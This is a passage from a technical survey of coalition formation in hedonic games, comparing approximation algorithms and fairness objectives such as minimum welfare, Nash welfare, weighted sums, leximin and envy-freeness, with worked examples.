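Under enemies aversion, a fast algorithm can at least determine whether everyone can have positive utility. Any clique of two or more agents splits into pairs, with one triangle if its size is odd. Everyone can therefore be in a clique with at least one friend exactly when the agents can be divided into pairs and triangles of mutual friends. Dividing a network into triangles alone is NP-hard, but it can be done quickly if pairs are also allowed. Elkind and colleagues use an algorithm for this that Pavol Hell and David Kirkpatrick published in 1984.

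If the algorithm finds such a division, everyone gets at least 1. Nobody can get more than n − 1, so the ratio is at most n − 1. If no such division exists, every partition leaves someone with 0 or less, so putting each agent in its own coalition is optimal.

With 100 mutual friends, the algorithm may return 50 pairs, which gives each agent 1, while the grand coalition would give each 99. Merging coalitions whenever all their members are mutual friends would fix this case, but it does not always help. Suppose the 100 agents form two groups of 50, and each agent is friends with everyone in their own group and one agent in the other. The algorithm may pair each agent with that one outside friend. No two of these pairs can merge, because each agent would then be with an enemy from the other group. Each agent therefore gets 1, while making each group a coalition would give each agent 49.

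The guarantee is better if some agent has few mutual friends, since the highest minimum cannot exceed that agent's number of friends. If one of 100 agents has only four mutual friends, the algorithm achieves at least a quarter of the highest minimum. A limit on coalition size helps in the same way. Pagano and Schlenga show that if coalitions can have at most s members, where s is at least 3, the method has a ratio of s − 1 for Nash welfare, and the same argument applies to the minimum. With coalitions of up to four, the worst-off agent gets at least a third of the highest minimum.

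### When the number of coalitions is limited

Limiting the number of coalitions makes the problem much harder under enemies aversion. Splitting 100 agents into pairs and triangles produces at least 34 coalitions, so a manager who can form only five teams can't use this method. Pagano and Schlenga prove that, for any fixed limit of three or more coalitions, deciding whether every agent can have positive utility is NP-complete. Therefore, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a finite ratio for minimum welfare under such a limit.

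The problem is easy with at most two coalitions. Any two agents who are not mutual friends must go into different coalitions, so placing one agent often determines where many others go. Each group of agents linked in this way has two possible placements. Dynamic programming can quickly choose a placement for each group that makes the smaller coalition as large as possible, because it only needs to track coalition sizes.

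Fast algorithms can come closer to the best outcome when agents have friends but no enemies, as in the class assignments of Waxman and colleagues. Their fast test for whether every pupil can have a friend in class also finds such an assignment if one exists. If each pupil names three friends, the worst-off pupil then has at least a third as many friends in class as under the best assignment. In general, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than half of the best possible number for the worst-off pupil unless P = NP, because it would solve the NP-hard problem of giving everyone two friends whenever this is possible.

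Waxman and colleagues show that giving everyone two friends in their class is easy when all friendships are mutual and everyone has at least k + 1 friends, where k is the number of classes. The algorithm looks for k separate cycles of friends, which must exist for everyone in k classes to have two friends. Each cycle starts a class, and pupils with two friends in a class join it. Any pupil still unplaced has at most one friend in each class, and therefore at least one friend among the other unplaced pupils. They can all join the same class, where each has at least two friends.

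### Friends appreciation and the agent with the fewest friends

Under friends appreciation, all of an agent's enemies together subtract less than 1, so we can determine the highest minimum to within 1. Let f_min be the smallest number of friends that any agent has. If f_min is 0, some agent can never get more than 0, and putting each agent in a separate coalition is optimal. Otherwise, the highest minimum is at most f_min, because an agent with f_min friends cannot get more. It is also above f_min − 1, because in the grand coalition every agent is with all their friends and loses less than 1 to enemies.

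An agent with exactly f_min friends must therefore be with all of them in every best partition. If one were missing, the agent would get at most f_min − 1, which is less than the highest minimum.

One algorithm puts two agents in the same coalition whenever a chain of friendships connects them. The resulting partition, the full grouping, places every agent with all their friends, but its total welfare can be a tiny fraction of the highest possible. Elkind and colleagues show that how well it does for the worst-off agent depends on whether any agent has only one friend.

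An agent with f friends has at most n − 1 − f enemies, so in the full grouping it gets at least

f − (n − 1 − f)/n.

If everyone has at least two friends, everyone gets at least 2 − (n − 3)/n = 1 + 3/n. If f_min is 2, the highest minimum is at most 2, so the ratio is at most

2 / (1 + 3/n) = 2n/(n + 3) = 2 − 6/(n + 3).

If an agent has only one friend, the guarantee drops to 1 − (n − 2)/n = 2/n. The highest minimum may be 1, so the ratio can be as high as n/2. The following values are for 100 agents.

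| Fewest friends of any agent | Guaranteed minimum | Ratio at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 1.10 |

Enemies can reduce an agent's utility by up to 1, which matters little to an agent with ten friends but can remove nearly all the utility of an agent with one.

An agent's utility in any partition is at most its number of friends. When everyone has at least two friends, the full grouping gives each agent more than half of that maximum, so the total is also more than half of the highest possible total. This single partition is therefore within a factor of 2 of the best result for both the total and the worst-off agent, and much closer if everyone has many friends.

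Both bounds are tight. In the two-friend case, Elkind and colleagues use a group of three mutual friends and a group of 97, with a single one-sided friendship from the small group to the large one. Because of this link, the full grouping puts everyone together, and two members of the small group get only 1.03. If the groups stay separate, everyone gets at least 2.

For one friend, they place the agents in a circle. Each agent regards the next as a friend, and each even-numbered agent also regards the one before it as a friend, so 1 and 2 are mutual friends, as are 3 and 4, and so on around the circle. The full grouping puts all 100 agents together, which leaves each odd-numbered agent with one friend, 98 enemies and a utility of 0.02. Splitting the circle into its 50 pairs of mutual friends would give every agent a utility of 1.

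### A lottery between two partitions

The full grouping fails in the circle because it follows unnecessary friendships. An agent with two friends can do without one of them, but an agent with only one friend must be with that friend for the minimum to be positive. Elkind and colleagues therefore consider a minimal grouping, which follows only the friendships of agents who have exactly one friend. In the circle, this gives the 50 pairs.

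The minimal grouping gives every agent with one friend at least the highest minimum utility that any partition can achieve, because any partition with a positive minimum must keep these groups together and can only add more enemies to them. But it guarantees nothing to agents with several friends, who may end up without partners.

For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 have only each other as friends. Agents 3 to 99 are all friends with one another and also regard agent 100 as a friend, while agent 100's friends are 1 and 3. The best partition is {1,2}, {3,100}, {4, ..., 99}, with a minimum of 1. The full grouping puts everyone together because agent 100 connects the two groups, so agents 1 and 2 get 0.02. The minimal grouping puts 1 and 2 together and leaves the other 98 alone with 0. The better of these two partitions therefore has a minimum of only 0.02.

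Tossing a coin to choose between them gives agents 1 and 2 an average of (0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.51 and agent 100 an average of (1.03 + 0)/2 = 0.515. Agents 3 to 99 average more than 48, because they have 97 friends each in the full grouping. The lowest average, 0.51, is more than half of the best minimum.

Elkind and colleagues adjust the probabilities to the game and state a ratio of 2 − 5/(n + 3). Their proof assumes that nobody gets less than 0 in the minimal grouping, which can be false if friendships are one-sided. Suppose 50 agents each have agent X as their only friend, while X regards all of them as enemies and has two friends among the remaining 49 agents. In the minimal grouping, X is with 50 enemies and no friends, so it gets −0.5. Under the proposed probabilities, the minimal grouping is chosen about two thirds of the time, so X's average is only about 0.01. If those 49 agents are all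 friends with each other, and one of X's two friends also regards X as a friend, there is a grouping in which the worst-off agent gets 0.5.

Choosing between the two groupings with a fair coin avoids this problem and gives a ratio of at most 2 − 4/(n + 2). For 100 agents, this is 1.96, compared with 1.95 for the original formula. An agent with one friend gets at least the highest minimum in the minimal grouping and slightly more than 0 in the full grouping, so its average is more than half the highest minimum. An agent with several friends gets more than 1 in the full grouping. If it gets at least 0 in the minimal grouping, its average is more than 1/2. This is also more than half the highest minimum, which is at most 1 when some agent has only one friend.

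The remaining case is an agent like X, whose group in the minimal grouping contains e enemies and no friends. X loses e/n there, but every partition with a positive minimum also has to keep these agents together and add a friend of X. The agents whose only friend is in this group then have at least e enemies, so the highest minimum is at most 1 − e/n. X's average is more than half of this bound. In the example, X's average is (1.03 − 0.5)/2 = 0.265, and the best possible minimum is 0.5.

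### What a lottery guarantees

There are two ways to measure how a lottery treats the worst-off agent. The expected minimum is the average, over all draws, of the lowest utility in each draw. The minimum expected utility is the lowest of the agents' average utilities. In the example with agents 1, 2 and 100, a fair coin has an expected minimum of (0.02 + 0)/2 = 0.01 but a minimum expected utility of 0.51.

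The expected minimum utility of a lottery is never higher than the minimum utility in its best partition, because an average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged. A lottery can therefore improve only the minimum expected utility, which is the measure Elkind and colleagues' guarantee applies to.

On that measure, a lottery can do better than every single partition. Suppose agents X, Y and Z have enemies aversion, Y is mutual friends with both X and Z, and X and Z are enemies. Y can be with only one of them, so the worst-off agent gets at most 0 in any single partition. If a coin flip decides whether X or Z joins Y, X and Z each get 1/2 on average and Y gets 1. The ratios above compare a lottery with the best single partition, so they do not show how close it comes to the best lottery.

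Whether the minimum expected utility is the right measure depends on how often the agents draw a partition. If they draw a new one every week for a year, each agent's expected utility describes fairly well what it gets on average. If they draw only once, the lottery gives everyone a fair chance without guaranteeing a fair result. In the 100-agent example, it always leaves someone with at most 0.02, even though some partition gives everyone at least 1.

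### Mutual friendships

If all friendships are mutual, no lottery is needed. Elkind and colleagues give a fast deterministic algorithm with a ratio of 2 − 4/(n + 2). If everyone has at least two friends, it uses the full grouping. Otherwise, it builds the partition in three stages:

1. Each agent with only one friend joins that friend. The resulting coalitions are stars, in which one agent is friends with all the others.
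2. Some of the remaining agents have friends only in these stars, so they have to join one. A matching algorithm assigns them so that the largest coalition stays as small as possible.
3. Everyone else has at least one friend among the agents still unplaced. If these agents number at most n/2 + 1, or if each has two friends among them, they form one coalition. Otherwise, the algorithm takes an agent with at most one unplaced friend. If the two have no other unplaced friends, they become a pair. If not, the agent joins an existing coalition that contains another of its friends. The algorithm repeats this until the rest can form one coalition.

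Everyone ends up with at least one friend, which guarantees a utility of at least 1 − (n/2 − 1)/n = 1/2 + 1/n in a coalition of at most n/2 + 1 agents. A larger coalition can arise in only two ways. Either it forms in the first two stages, where every partition with a positive minimum utility must contain a coalition of that size, or it is a final coalition in which everyone has two friends and therefore a utility above 1. The highest possible minimum utility is at most 1 because some agent has only one friend, so the ratio is at most 1/(1/2 + 1/n) = 2 − 4/(n + 2).

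The algorithm can lose this much. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are all friends, and agents 3 to 100 form a line in which neighbors are friends. Pairing 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on gives every agent a utility of 1. The algorithm instead pairs 99 with 100, then adds 98, 97 and so on until 51 agents remain. These 51 form the other coalition, in which agent 51 has one friend and 49 enemies, so its utility is 0.51.

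Mutual friendships also make total welfare easier to approximate. A connected coalition of k agents has at least k − 1 friendships, and each counts for both agents, so friends add at least 2(k − 1). Enemies subtract less than k − 1. The full grouping therefore keeps more than half the value of all friendships, so the approximation ratio is below 2.

If the friendships also contain no cycles, a fast algorithm can find the best possible outcome for the worst-off agent. Any coalition that is not a star can then be split into stars without hurting the worst-off agent. The worst-off agents are the outer members of the largest star, so the task is to make the largest star as small as possible. Elkind and colleagues observe that this is also the task in a fractional game on the same network, for which fast algorithms already existed.

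The two kinds of games differ once there are cycles. If 100 agents form a ring of mutual friends, the grand coalition is best for the worst-off under friends appreciation, because everyone gets 2 − 97/100 = 1.03 instead of 1 in pairs. In the fractional game, everyone gets 2/100 in the grand coalition and 1/2 in pairs.

### Spreading the unmatched agents in fractional games

In *Welfare Maximization in Fractional Hedonic Games*, Aziz and colleagues give an algorithm for symmetric fractional games with values of 0 or 1. It guarantees the worst-off agent at least a third of the highest possible minimum. Like their algorithm for total welfare, it starts by forming as many pairs of friends as possible. If everyone is paired, each agent gets 1/2. No agent can get as much as 1 in such a game, so 1/2 is more than half the highest possible minimum.

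The algorithm for total welfare leaves any unmatched agents alone, with utility 0. The algorithm for minimum welfare instead adds each of them to a pair that contains one of its friends. Such a pair exists for every unmatched agent that has a friend, because unmatched agents are never friends with each other. If an agent has no friends, the highest possible minimum is 0 anyway.

The algorithm spreads the unmatched agents across the pairs as evenly as possible. It first minimizes ℓ, the largest number of agents added to any pair, and then minimizes the number of pairs that receive ℓ agents. This is a network flow problem, which can be solved quickly. Each coalition has at most ℓ + 2 members, and each agent has at least one friend in its coalition, so every agent gets at least 1/(ℓ + 2).

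If ℓ is 1, this is 1/3, and the highest minimum is below 1, so the ratio is below 3. If ℓ is 2 or more, the unmatched agents compete for too few friends, and no partition can treat them much better. Aziz and colleagues prove this by looking at the pairs that received ℓ agents and any pairs these agents could have been moved to. In each of these pairs, only one member has friends among the unmatched agents assigned to them, because otherwise one more pair could have been formed.

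We call these members leaders. These unmatched agents have no friends except leaders, and there are more than ℓ − 1 such agents per leader. Every partition therefore has a coalition with more than ℓ − 1 of these agents per leader, and each of these agents in that coalition gets less than 1/ℓ. The ratio is then at most (ℓ + 2)/ℓ, which is no more than 2.

An example that nearly reaches the ratio of 3 adds one agent to the two groups of 50 in which each agent also has one friend in the other group. The extra agent is friends with everyone in the first group. The algorithm may again pair the agents across the groups and then add the extra agent to one of the pairs, where it gets 1/3. If the extra agent instead joined the first group and the second group stayed together, everyone would get at least 49/50, which is 2.94 times the 1/3 that the extra agent gets from the algorithm.

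This guarantee does not extend to games where some friends are worth more than others. If no value is negative, the grand coalition gives each agent at least 1/n of the value of its best friend. No coalition can give the agent more than (n − 1)/n of that value, so the grand coalition has a ratio of at most n − 1. For total welfare, unequal values make little difference. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017) proves that a maximum-weight matching has a ratio of 2 in all symmetric fractional games, which improves on the earlier bound of 4.

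### Is fairness the harder goal?

The table lists the ratios that fast algorithms can guarantee for each measure.

| Game | Total welfare | Minimum welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Additively separable, any values | n | none that is finite |
| Enemies aversion | n | n − 1 |
| Friends appreciation | 4 | n/2, or below 2 with a lottery |
| Friends appreciation, at least two friends each | below 2 | below 2 |
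| Friends appreciation, mutual friendships | below 2 | below 2 |
| Symmetric fractional, values 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Symmetric fractional, no negative values | 2 | n − 1 |

The factor of 4 for total welfare under friends appreciation is an average over the algorithm's random choices. Flammini and colleagues get arbitrarily close to it without randomness when n is large. The factor below 2 for a lottery applies to the minimum expected utility.

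In general additively separable games, the worst-off agent's welfare is harder to approximate than total welfare. A matching gives some guarantee for total welfare, but no fast algorithm can give any guarantee for the worst-off agent unless P = NP. Under enemies aversion, the two goals are about equally hard, because a ratio of n^(1−ε) is impossible for both. Under friends appreciation, the difference comes entirely from agents with a single friend whose friendship may be one-sided. An algorithm for total welfare can give such an agent almost nothing, while an algorithm for minimum welfare has to take that agent into account.

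In the remaining rows, a higher number may only mean that nobody has found a better algorithm yet. These results do not rule out a ratio of 2 for the minimum in fractional games with values of 0 or 1. Elkind and colleagues also leave open whether a fast deterministic algorithm can achieve a constant ratio for the minimum in all games with friends appreciation. The known hardness result for these games only rules out finding the exact optimum quickly.

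## Can a single objective balance the total against the worst-off agent?

The best-known candidate for a single objective that balances total welfare against the worst-off agent is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' utilities. According to *On Optimal Tradeoffs between EFX and Nash Welfare* (2023), a paper on dividing goods, researchers often describe it as a measure between total and minimum welfare. But in coalition formation, it is a compromise only among partitions that give every agent a positive utility. If such a partition exists, maximizing Nash welfare excludes every partition that leaves someone with 0, however much the others would gain. In the four-agent line, maximizing Nash welfare selects {A,B}, {C,D} even if B and C are worth 1,000 to each other, so it can reduce total welfare as much as maximizing the minimum does.

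### Trading percentages

Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, compares giving two agents utilities of 4 each with giving them 2 and 6. The total is 8 in both cases, but the products are 16 and 12. For any fixed total, the product is highest when everyone gets the same. The geometric mean also depends on the size of the utilities, since doubling every utility doubles it.

Nash welfare is the product of the agents' utilities, so it depends on each agent's percentage gain or loss. If one agent has utility 1 and another has 10, doubling the first agent's utility justifies reducing the second's to 6, because the product rises from 10 to 12, but not to 4, because the product would fall to 8. Percentages don't depend on units, so rescaling one agent's utilities never changes the ranking of partitions. Endriss reports that Nash welfare is essentially the only measure with this property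 that also meets four basic conditions: it treats all agents alike, ranks an outcome higher if everyone is better off, ignores agents whose utility stays the same, and never falls when a transfer makes two agents more equal without changing their total.

Another argument for Nash welfare comes from research on dividing indivisible goods. Among rules that consider only the agents' utilities, maximizing Nash welfare is the only one that always limits envy to a single good, meaning that any envy one agent has of another would disappear if one good were removed from the other's share. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) proves that it is still the only such rule if the guarantee allows removing any larger fixed number of goods. The argument does not carry over directly to coalitions, because partners have preferences of their own, and moving one of them affects everyone in two coalitions.

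### Hosts and guests

Nash welfare can favor a partition with a lower minimum if enough other agents gain. Aziz and colleagues show this with ten agents, five hosts and five guests, who have fractional preferences and value each friend at 1. Each host is friends with every other host and with all but one of the guests, a different one for each host. No two guests are friends.

Five host-guest pairs give everyone 1/2. No partition has a higher minimum, because some coalition must have at least as many guests as hosts, and a guest in that coalition is friends with at most half of its members.

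The alternative has two coalitions of five, one with three hosts and two guests and the other with two hosts and three guests. The guests can be placed so that each is friends with every host in its coalition. Each host then gets 4/5, each guest in the first coalition gets 3/5, and each guest in the second gets 2/5. Compared with the pairs, the five hosts each gain 60 per cent, two guests each gain 20 per cent, and three guests each lose 20 per cent.

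| Partition | Minimum | Total | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Two coalitions of four and a pair | 0.5 | 6 | 0.59 |
| Two coalitions of five | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0.61 |

The middle row improves on the pairs without making any agent worse off. When two hosts form a coalition with two guests who are friends of both, the hosts get 3/4 and the guests still get 1/2. The best partition by leximin consists of two such coalitions and a pair. The two coalitions of five exceed its total by only 0.4, but they still have higher Nash welfare.

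### When larger coalitions outweigh evenness

In May 2026, Pagano and Schlenga published the first study of Nash welfare in additively separable games. They show that maximizing it can produce very uneven coalitions. Under enemies aversion, if every agent has positive utility, Nash welfare always rises when an agent leaves a coalition of three or more for one that is at least as large and consists only of that agent's mutual friends.

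Suppose that among ten agents, X and Y are enemies and all other pairs are mutual friends. X and Y must be in different coalitions, and the other eight can join either.

| Coalition sizes | Minimum | Total | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 3 | 42 | 4.08 |
| 7 and 3 | 2 | 48 | 4.32 |
| 8 and 2 | 1 | 58 | 4.74 |
| 9 and 1 | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Nash welfare is highest when either X or Y has a single partner and the other eight agents are together. A product favors evenness only when the total is fixed, and here the total grows as the coalitions become more unequal. Maximizing Nash welfare therefore gives almost the same partition as maximizing the total, except that it leaves nobody alone.

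### Computing a partition with high Nash welfare

Pagano and Schlenga prove that maximizing Nash welfare is NP-hard under enemies aversion, even if all friendships are mutual. Like the proof for fractional games, theirs reduces from the problem of partitioning a three-colored network into triangles, where links join only nodes of different colors. A group of mutual friends then has at most three members, so no agent's utility can exceed 2. Nash welfare reaches 2 only if every agent's coalition is a triangle.

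Their approximation algorithm for enemies aversion divides the agents into pairs and triangles of mutual friends. Elkind and colleagues use the same division to protect the worst-off agent, with the same approximation ratio of n − 1.

For friends appreciation with mutual friendships, Pagano and Schlenga achieve a ratio of 2n. Their algorithm starts with pairs and triangles of friends that cover as many agents as possible. The uncovered agents and some members of pairs then move to coalitions they prefer, as long as no move leaves someone without a friend. Each move raises total welfare, so the process soon stops.

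Every coalition is then either a triangle or a star, in which one agent is friends with all the others. An agent can have a utility below 1/2 only in a star with more than half of all agents. The outer agents of that star have no friends except the center, so every partition with positive Nash welfare must keep them with the center. Everyone else gets at least 1/2 and would get less than n in any other partition, which gives the ratio of 2n.

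Putting everyone in one coalition gives a better guarantee. An agent with f friends can get at most f. In the grand coalition, an agent with one friend gets 2/n, and an agent with at least two friends gets more than half of f. Every agent therefore gets at least 2/n of its maximum, so the ratio for Nash welfare is at most n/2. For 100 agents, this bound is 50 instead of 200. It holds even if friendships are one-sided. If everyone has at least two friends, the ratio is below 2, as it is for the total and the minimum.

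The algorithm with pairs and triangles can do much better than the grand coalition on some networks. If 100 agents form 50 separate pairs of friends, the algorithm gives everyone 1, while the grand coalition gives everyone 0.02. If all 100 are friends with each other, the algorithm may stop at 50 pairs, which give everyone 1, while the grand coalition gives everyone 99. Running both methods and keeping the better result handles both cases.

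For additively separable games more broadly, Pagano and Schlenga prove that no fast algorithm guarantees an approximation ratio below 1.0000759 unless P = NP. They reduce from a problem in which firms hire workers and both sides have preferences. In the resulting game, firms strongly dislike each other, so each coalition contains at most one firm and its workers. The result holds even if the only values are 0, 1, 2 and one large negative number.

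If any values are allowed, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a finite ratio unless P = NP. As with minimum welfare, such an algorithm would have to determine whether all agents can have positive utility at once.

### Coalitions of two and coalitions of three

If coalitions can have at most two members, a fast algorithm can maximize Nash welfare in every additively separable game. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of its factors' logarithms, so the algorithm weights each pair of agents who value each other positively by the logarithm of the product of their two values. It then uses these pairs to find the matching that includes every agent and has the highest total weight.

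When maximizing Nash welfare, the algorithm cannot replace two agents' values for each other with their average, as it can for total welfare. Suppose A values B at 4 and C values D at 4, but B values A at 0 and D values C at 0. A and C value each other at 1, as do B and D, and all other pairs are incompatible. The pairs {A,B} and {C,D} have a total of 8 and a Nash welfare of 0, while {A,C} and {B,D} have a total of 4 and a Nash welfare of 1. Averaging would make every agent appear to get 2 in the first partition.

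With a limit of three members per coalition, the problem becomes NP-hard, because finding the best partition can again require dividing a network into triangles. It is also NP-hard for any larger fixed limit. These results hold even in symmetric games with only two possible values, as long as one is positive, so they apply to enemies aversion and friends appreciation.

Under enemies aversion, the same divide appears when the number of coalitions is limited. If the limit is three or more, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates Nash welfare within a finite ratio unless P = NP, as is also true for the minimum utility. If the limit is two, once incompatible agents are separated, the remaining choices affect Nash welfare only through the sizes of the coalitions. The grand coalition is best if everyone can be together. Otherwise, Pagano and Schlenga make the smaller coalition as small as possible.

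This rule needs a correction because, in the game with ten agents, it would leave X alone and give a Nash welfare of 0 instead of 4.74. The algorithm should find the smallest possible size that is at least two. Dynamic programming over the possible sizes quickly finds this size, as well as the most even split for a designer who wants to maximize the minimum.

### Leaving without harming anyone

In symmetric games, a partition with positive Nash welfare is stable in the sense that no agent can gain by leaving its coalition without harming someone it leaves behind. If its departure harmed nobody, none of its partners would value it positively. By symmetry, it would value none of them positively, so its utility could not be positive, which contradicts the positive Nash welfare.

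The literature calls this contractual Nash stability. Pagano and Schlenga point out that any finite approximation of Nash welfare guarantees it, provided that some partition gives everyone positive utility. They know of no comparable guarantee for approximate optima of total welfare. But the argument for Nash welfare requires only that everyone has positive utility, so it also applies to any partition whose minimum utility is positive.

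The property is useful only if agents need their partners' permission to leave. Suppose A, B and C are mutual friends and D's only friend is B. Under enemies aversion, the partition {A,C}, {B,D} has the highest Nash welfare, since everyone gets 1. B would get 2 by joining A and C, who would also benefit, but D would be left with 0. If B can leave without D's permission, the partition is unstable.

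### Where Nash welfare breaks down

Nash welfare is undefined when any agent has negative utility, so it cannot rank some partitions that a designer may have to consider. For example, if three agents are mutually incompatible and only two teams are allowed, two of them must share a team, so no permitted partition is individually rational. The designer can still compare these partitions by total or minimum utility.

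Nash welfare also fails to distinguish between partitions if some agent cannot have a positive utility. Suppose 99 agents are all friends with one another and one more agent has no friends. Nash welfare is 0 whether the 99 are kept together or everyone is left alone. Pagano and Schlenga suggest leaving agents without friends out of the calculation. This works here, but not under enemies aversion when one agent is friends with three others who are enemies of each other. All four have a friend, but only one pair can form, so the designer needs another rule to choose who is left alone.

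Another objection is that Nash welfare may depend on an unfair starting point. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, note that the bargaining arguments for Nash welfare measure gains from what each party would have if bargaining failed. If this starting point is unfair, the outcome may be too. In a hedonic game, the starting point is being alone, which may be much worse for some agents than for others.

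Suppose X earns 8 alone and Y earns nothing. In one partition, they earn 10 and 4, and in another, 9 and 7. The second has a higher total and a higher minimum income. But their gains over being alone are 2 and 4 in the first partition and 1 and 7 in the second. Nash welfare, the product of these gains, is therefore higher in the first, at 8 compared with 7. Subtracting each agent's income when alone removes the information that X was better off to begin with.

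Chen and Hooker also object that ignoring the scale of each agent's utilities arguably rules out the comparisons needed to judge fairness. Agents can't gain priority by multiplying all their reported values, but the measure also ignores real differences in how much a partition matters to them.

Nash welfare also sets no lower limit on what the worst-off agent gets, except that it must be above 0. A large enough gain for one agent can offset almost any loss to another. For example, two agents with 4 each have the same Nash welfare as one with 0.01 and one with 1,600.

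### Setting the priority with a parameter

Nash welfare belongs to a family of measures called alpha-fairness, in which a number α determines how much priority worse-off agents get. According to *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, α = 0 gives total welfare, α = 1 gives Nash welfare, and an infinite α gives minimum welfare. For other values of α, the measure is the sum of uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) over all agents.

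Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, describe the resulting trade-off. If one agent has utility 10 and another has utility 1, a small gain for the worse-off agent justifies a loss to the other 10^α times as large. This factor is 1 for total welfare (α = 0), 10 for Nash welfare (α = 1), and 100 for α = 2.

The value of α also determines whether a large gain for one agent can justify leaving another with nothing. With α = 1/2, giving two agents 0 and 16 is as good as giving them 4 each. With α = 2, if both have 4, no gain for one can justify reducing the other to 2 or less. Chen and Hooker object that α has no clear meaning apart from these trade-offs, so it is hard to say which value suits a given application.

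### Weighted sums

A designer can also maximize a weighted sum of the two measures:

(1 − λ) × total welfare + λ × minimum welfare,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The ratio λ/(1 − λ) is the amount of total welfare the designer would give up to raise the minimum by 1. In the four-agent line, raising the minimum from 0 to 1 reduces the total by 16, so the fair partition wins only if λ is above 16/17, or about 0.94. If B and C are worth 1,000 to each other, λ must exceed 0.9995. Among the three partitions of hosts and guests in the table, any λ above 0.8 is enough to prefer the two coalitions of four and a pair to the two coalitions of five.

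A weight that protects the worst-off agent in one game may therefore not do so in another. *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings* (Bossert and Kamaga, 2018) gives conditions that characterize these weighted sums as a class, but a designer still has to choose the weight. Chen and Hooker regard choosing the weight as the main difficulty with the approach.

Weighted sums can also fail to select a compromise. If the four agents had another partition with a total of 10 and a minimum of 0.4, no value of λ would select it, because it scores higher than the partition with a total of 20 only if minimum welfare has more than 25 times the weight of total welfare, and higher than the one with a total of 4 only if minimum welfare has less than 10 times the weight.

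Another weakness is that the extra weight applies only to the lowest utility. If A and D both have utility 0, raising A to 1 while D stays at 0 counts no more than raising B's utility by 1. One could assign decreasing weights to the lowest utility, the second lowest, and so on, but would then have to justify more weights.

Chen and Hooker discuss a method by Hooker and Williams whose parameter, Δ, is easier to interpret. The method treats agents whose utility is within Δ of the lowest as disadvantaged and counts each of them at the lowest utility. It counts every other agent at its own utility minus Δ. In the four-agent line, pairing B with C scores 2(10 − Δ) if Δ is at most 10, while the fair partition scores 4, so the fair partition wins if Δ is above 8. The drawback is that the method ignores differences among disadvantaged agents, which Chen and Hooker address by combining the threshold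 with leximin.

### Unlimited priority under leximin

Leximin considers everyone's utility and needs no weights, but it gives worse-off agents unlimited priority. For example, it rules out a change that lowers the utility of the worst-off of 100 agents from 1 to 0.9, even if the other 99 would rise from 2 to 1,000. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) describes this as a kind of dictatorship by whoever is worst off among those affected.

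Chen and Hooker give the example of a patient with an incurable disease who can benefit only slightly from very expensive treatment. Maximizing the minimum could mean spending almost the entire budget on this patient and leaving everyone else equally badly off. Leximin would distribute any remaining resources but would not prevent this spending. How much this matters depends on the application. At the three schools, the leximin search reduced the total by less than 3 per cent compared with the benchmark.

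Leximin is also awkward to express as a single number. For 100 pupils with up to three friends each in their class, one could sort their utilities from lowest to highest and read them as the digits of a base-4 number. The lowest utility would then have a weight of about 4 × 10⁵⁹ and the highest a weight of 1. Chen and Hooker warn that such large differences cause numerical errors, so programs usually compare or optimize the utilities one after another.

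### Which comparisons between agents are meaningful?

d'Aspremont and Gevers characterize total welfare and leximin by conditions that differ only in which comparisons between agents are possible. To maximize the total, one must be able to compare gains, but not levels. Adding 100 to one agent's utility in every partition does not affect the ranking, although it may change who is worst off.

Leximin requires comparing agents' utility levels, but not the sizes of their gains. Suppose one partition gives two agents utilities of 1 and 6, and another gives them 4 each. The second has the higher total and the higher minimum. Squaring every utility changes the totals to 37 and 32, so total welfare now favors the first partition, but leximin still favors the second.

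The table lists each objective's assumptions and shows how it weighs a small gain for a worst-off agent with utility 1 against a loss to an agent with utility 10.

| Objective | What must be comparable | Maximum loss per unit gained |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Gains | 1 |
| Nash welfare | Percentage gains, measured from being alone | 10 |
| Weighted sum | Gains and levels | 1/(1 − λ) |
| Leximin | Levels | Unlimited, if the other agent stays better off |

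A designer who cannot justify any of these exchange rates can instead set a minimum that every agent must get and maximize the total among the partitions that meet it. For a school, "at least one friend for every pupil" is easier to discuss with parents than a value of λ or α. The requirement still implies a trade-off, because it puts each pupil's first friend ahead of any gain in the total but gives no such priority to a second friend. If no partition meets the requirement, the school has to decide which pupils go without a friend.

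## What can an agent fairly claim, judged by its own preferences?

A rule such as "at least one friend for every pupil" treats one friend as worth the same to everyone. Other fairness standards base an agent's claim only on its own preferences. The best known is envy-freeness. *Stable and Envy-free Partitions in Hedonic Games* (Barrot and Yokoo, 2019) points out that envy-freeness makes sense even if agents only rank coalitions, with no common scale of utility.

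### Envy

An agent envies another if it would rather have that agent's place. In an additive game, i envies j if j's partners are worth more to i than i's own partners are. A partition is envy-free if no agent envies an agent in another coalition.

Two partitions are always envy-free. If everyone is alone, all places are equally good, and if everyone is together, there is no other coalition to envy. In the four-agent line, no other partition is envy-free. When B and C work together, A would prefer C's place beside B. When the agents form {A,B} and {C,D}, B would prefer D's place beside C. The grand coalition gives everyone a negative utility, so the only partition in this game that is both envy-free and individually rational is the one where every agent is alone.

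Envy-freeness is therefore useful only when combined with another requirement, and it may be impossible to satisfy both. Neither of the two envy-free partitions of the line is Pareto optimal. Aziz and colleagues give an even smaller example in which envy-freeness conflicts with Nash stability, which requires that no agent would rather join another coalition or be alone. Suppose X and Y value each other at 3, as do Y and Z, while X and Z value each other at −7. If everyone is alone, Y wants to join X or Z. If X and Z are together, with or without Y, both want to leave. If Y is with only one of the others, say X, the partition is Nash stable, but Z envies X.

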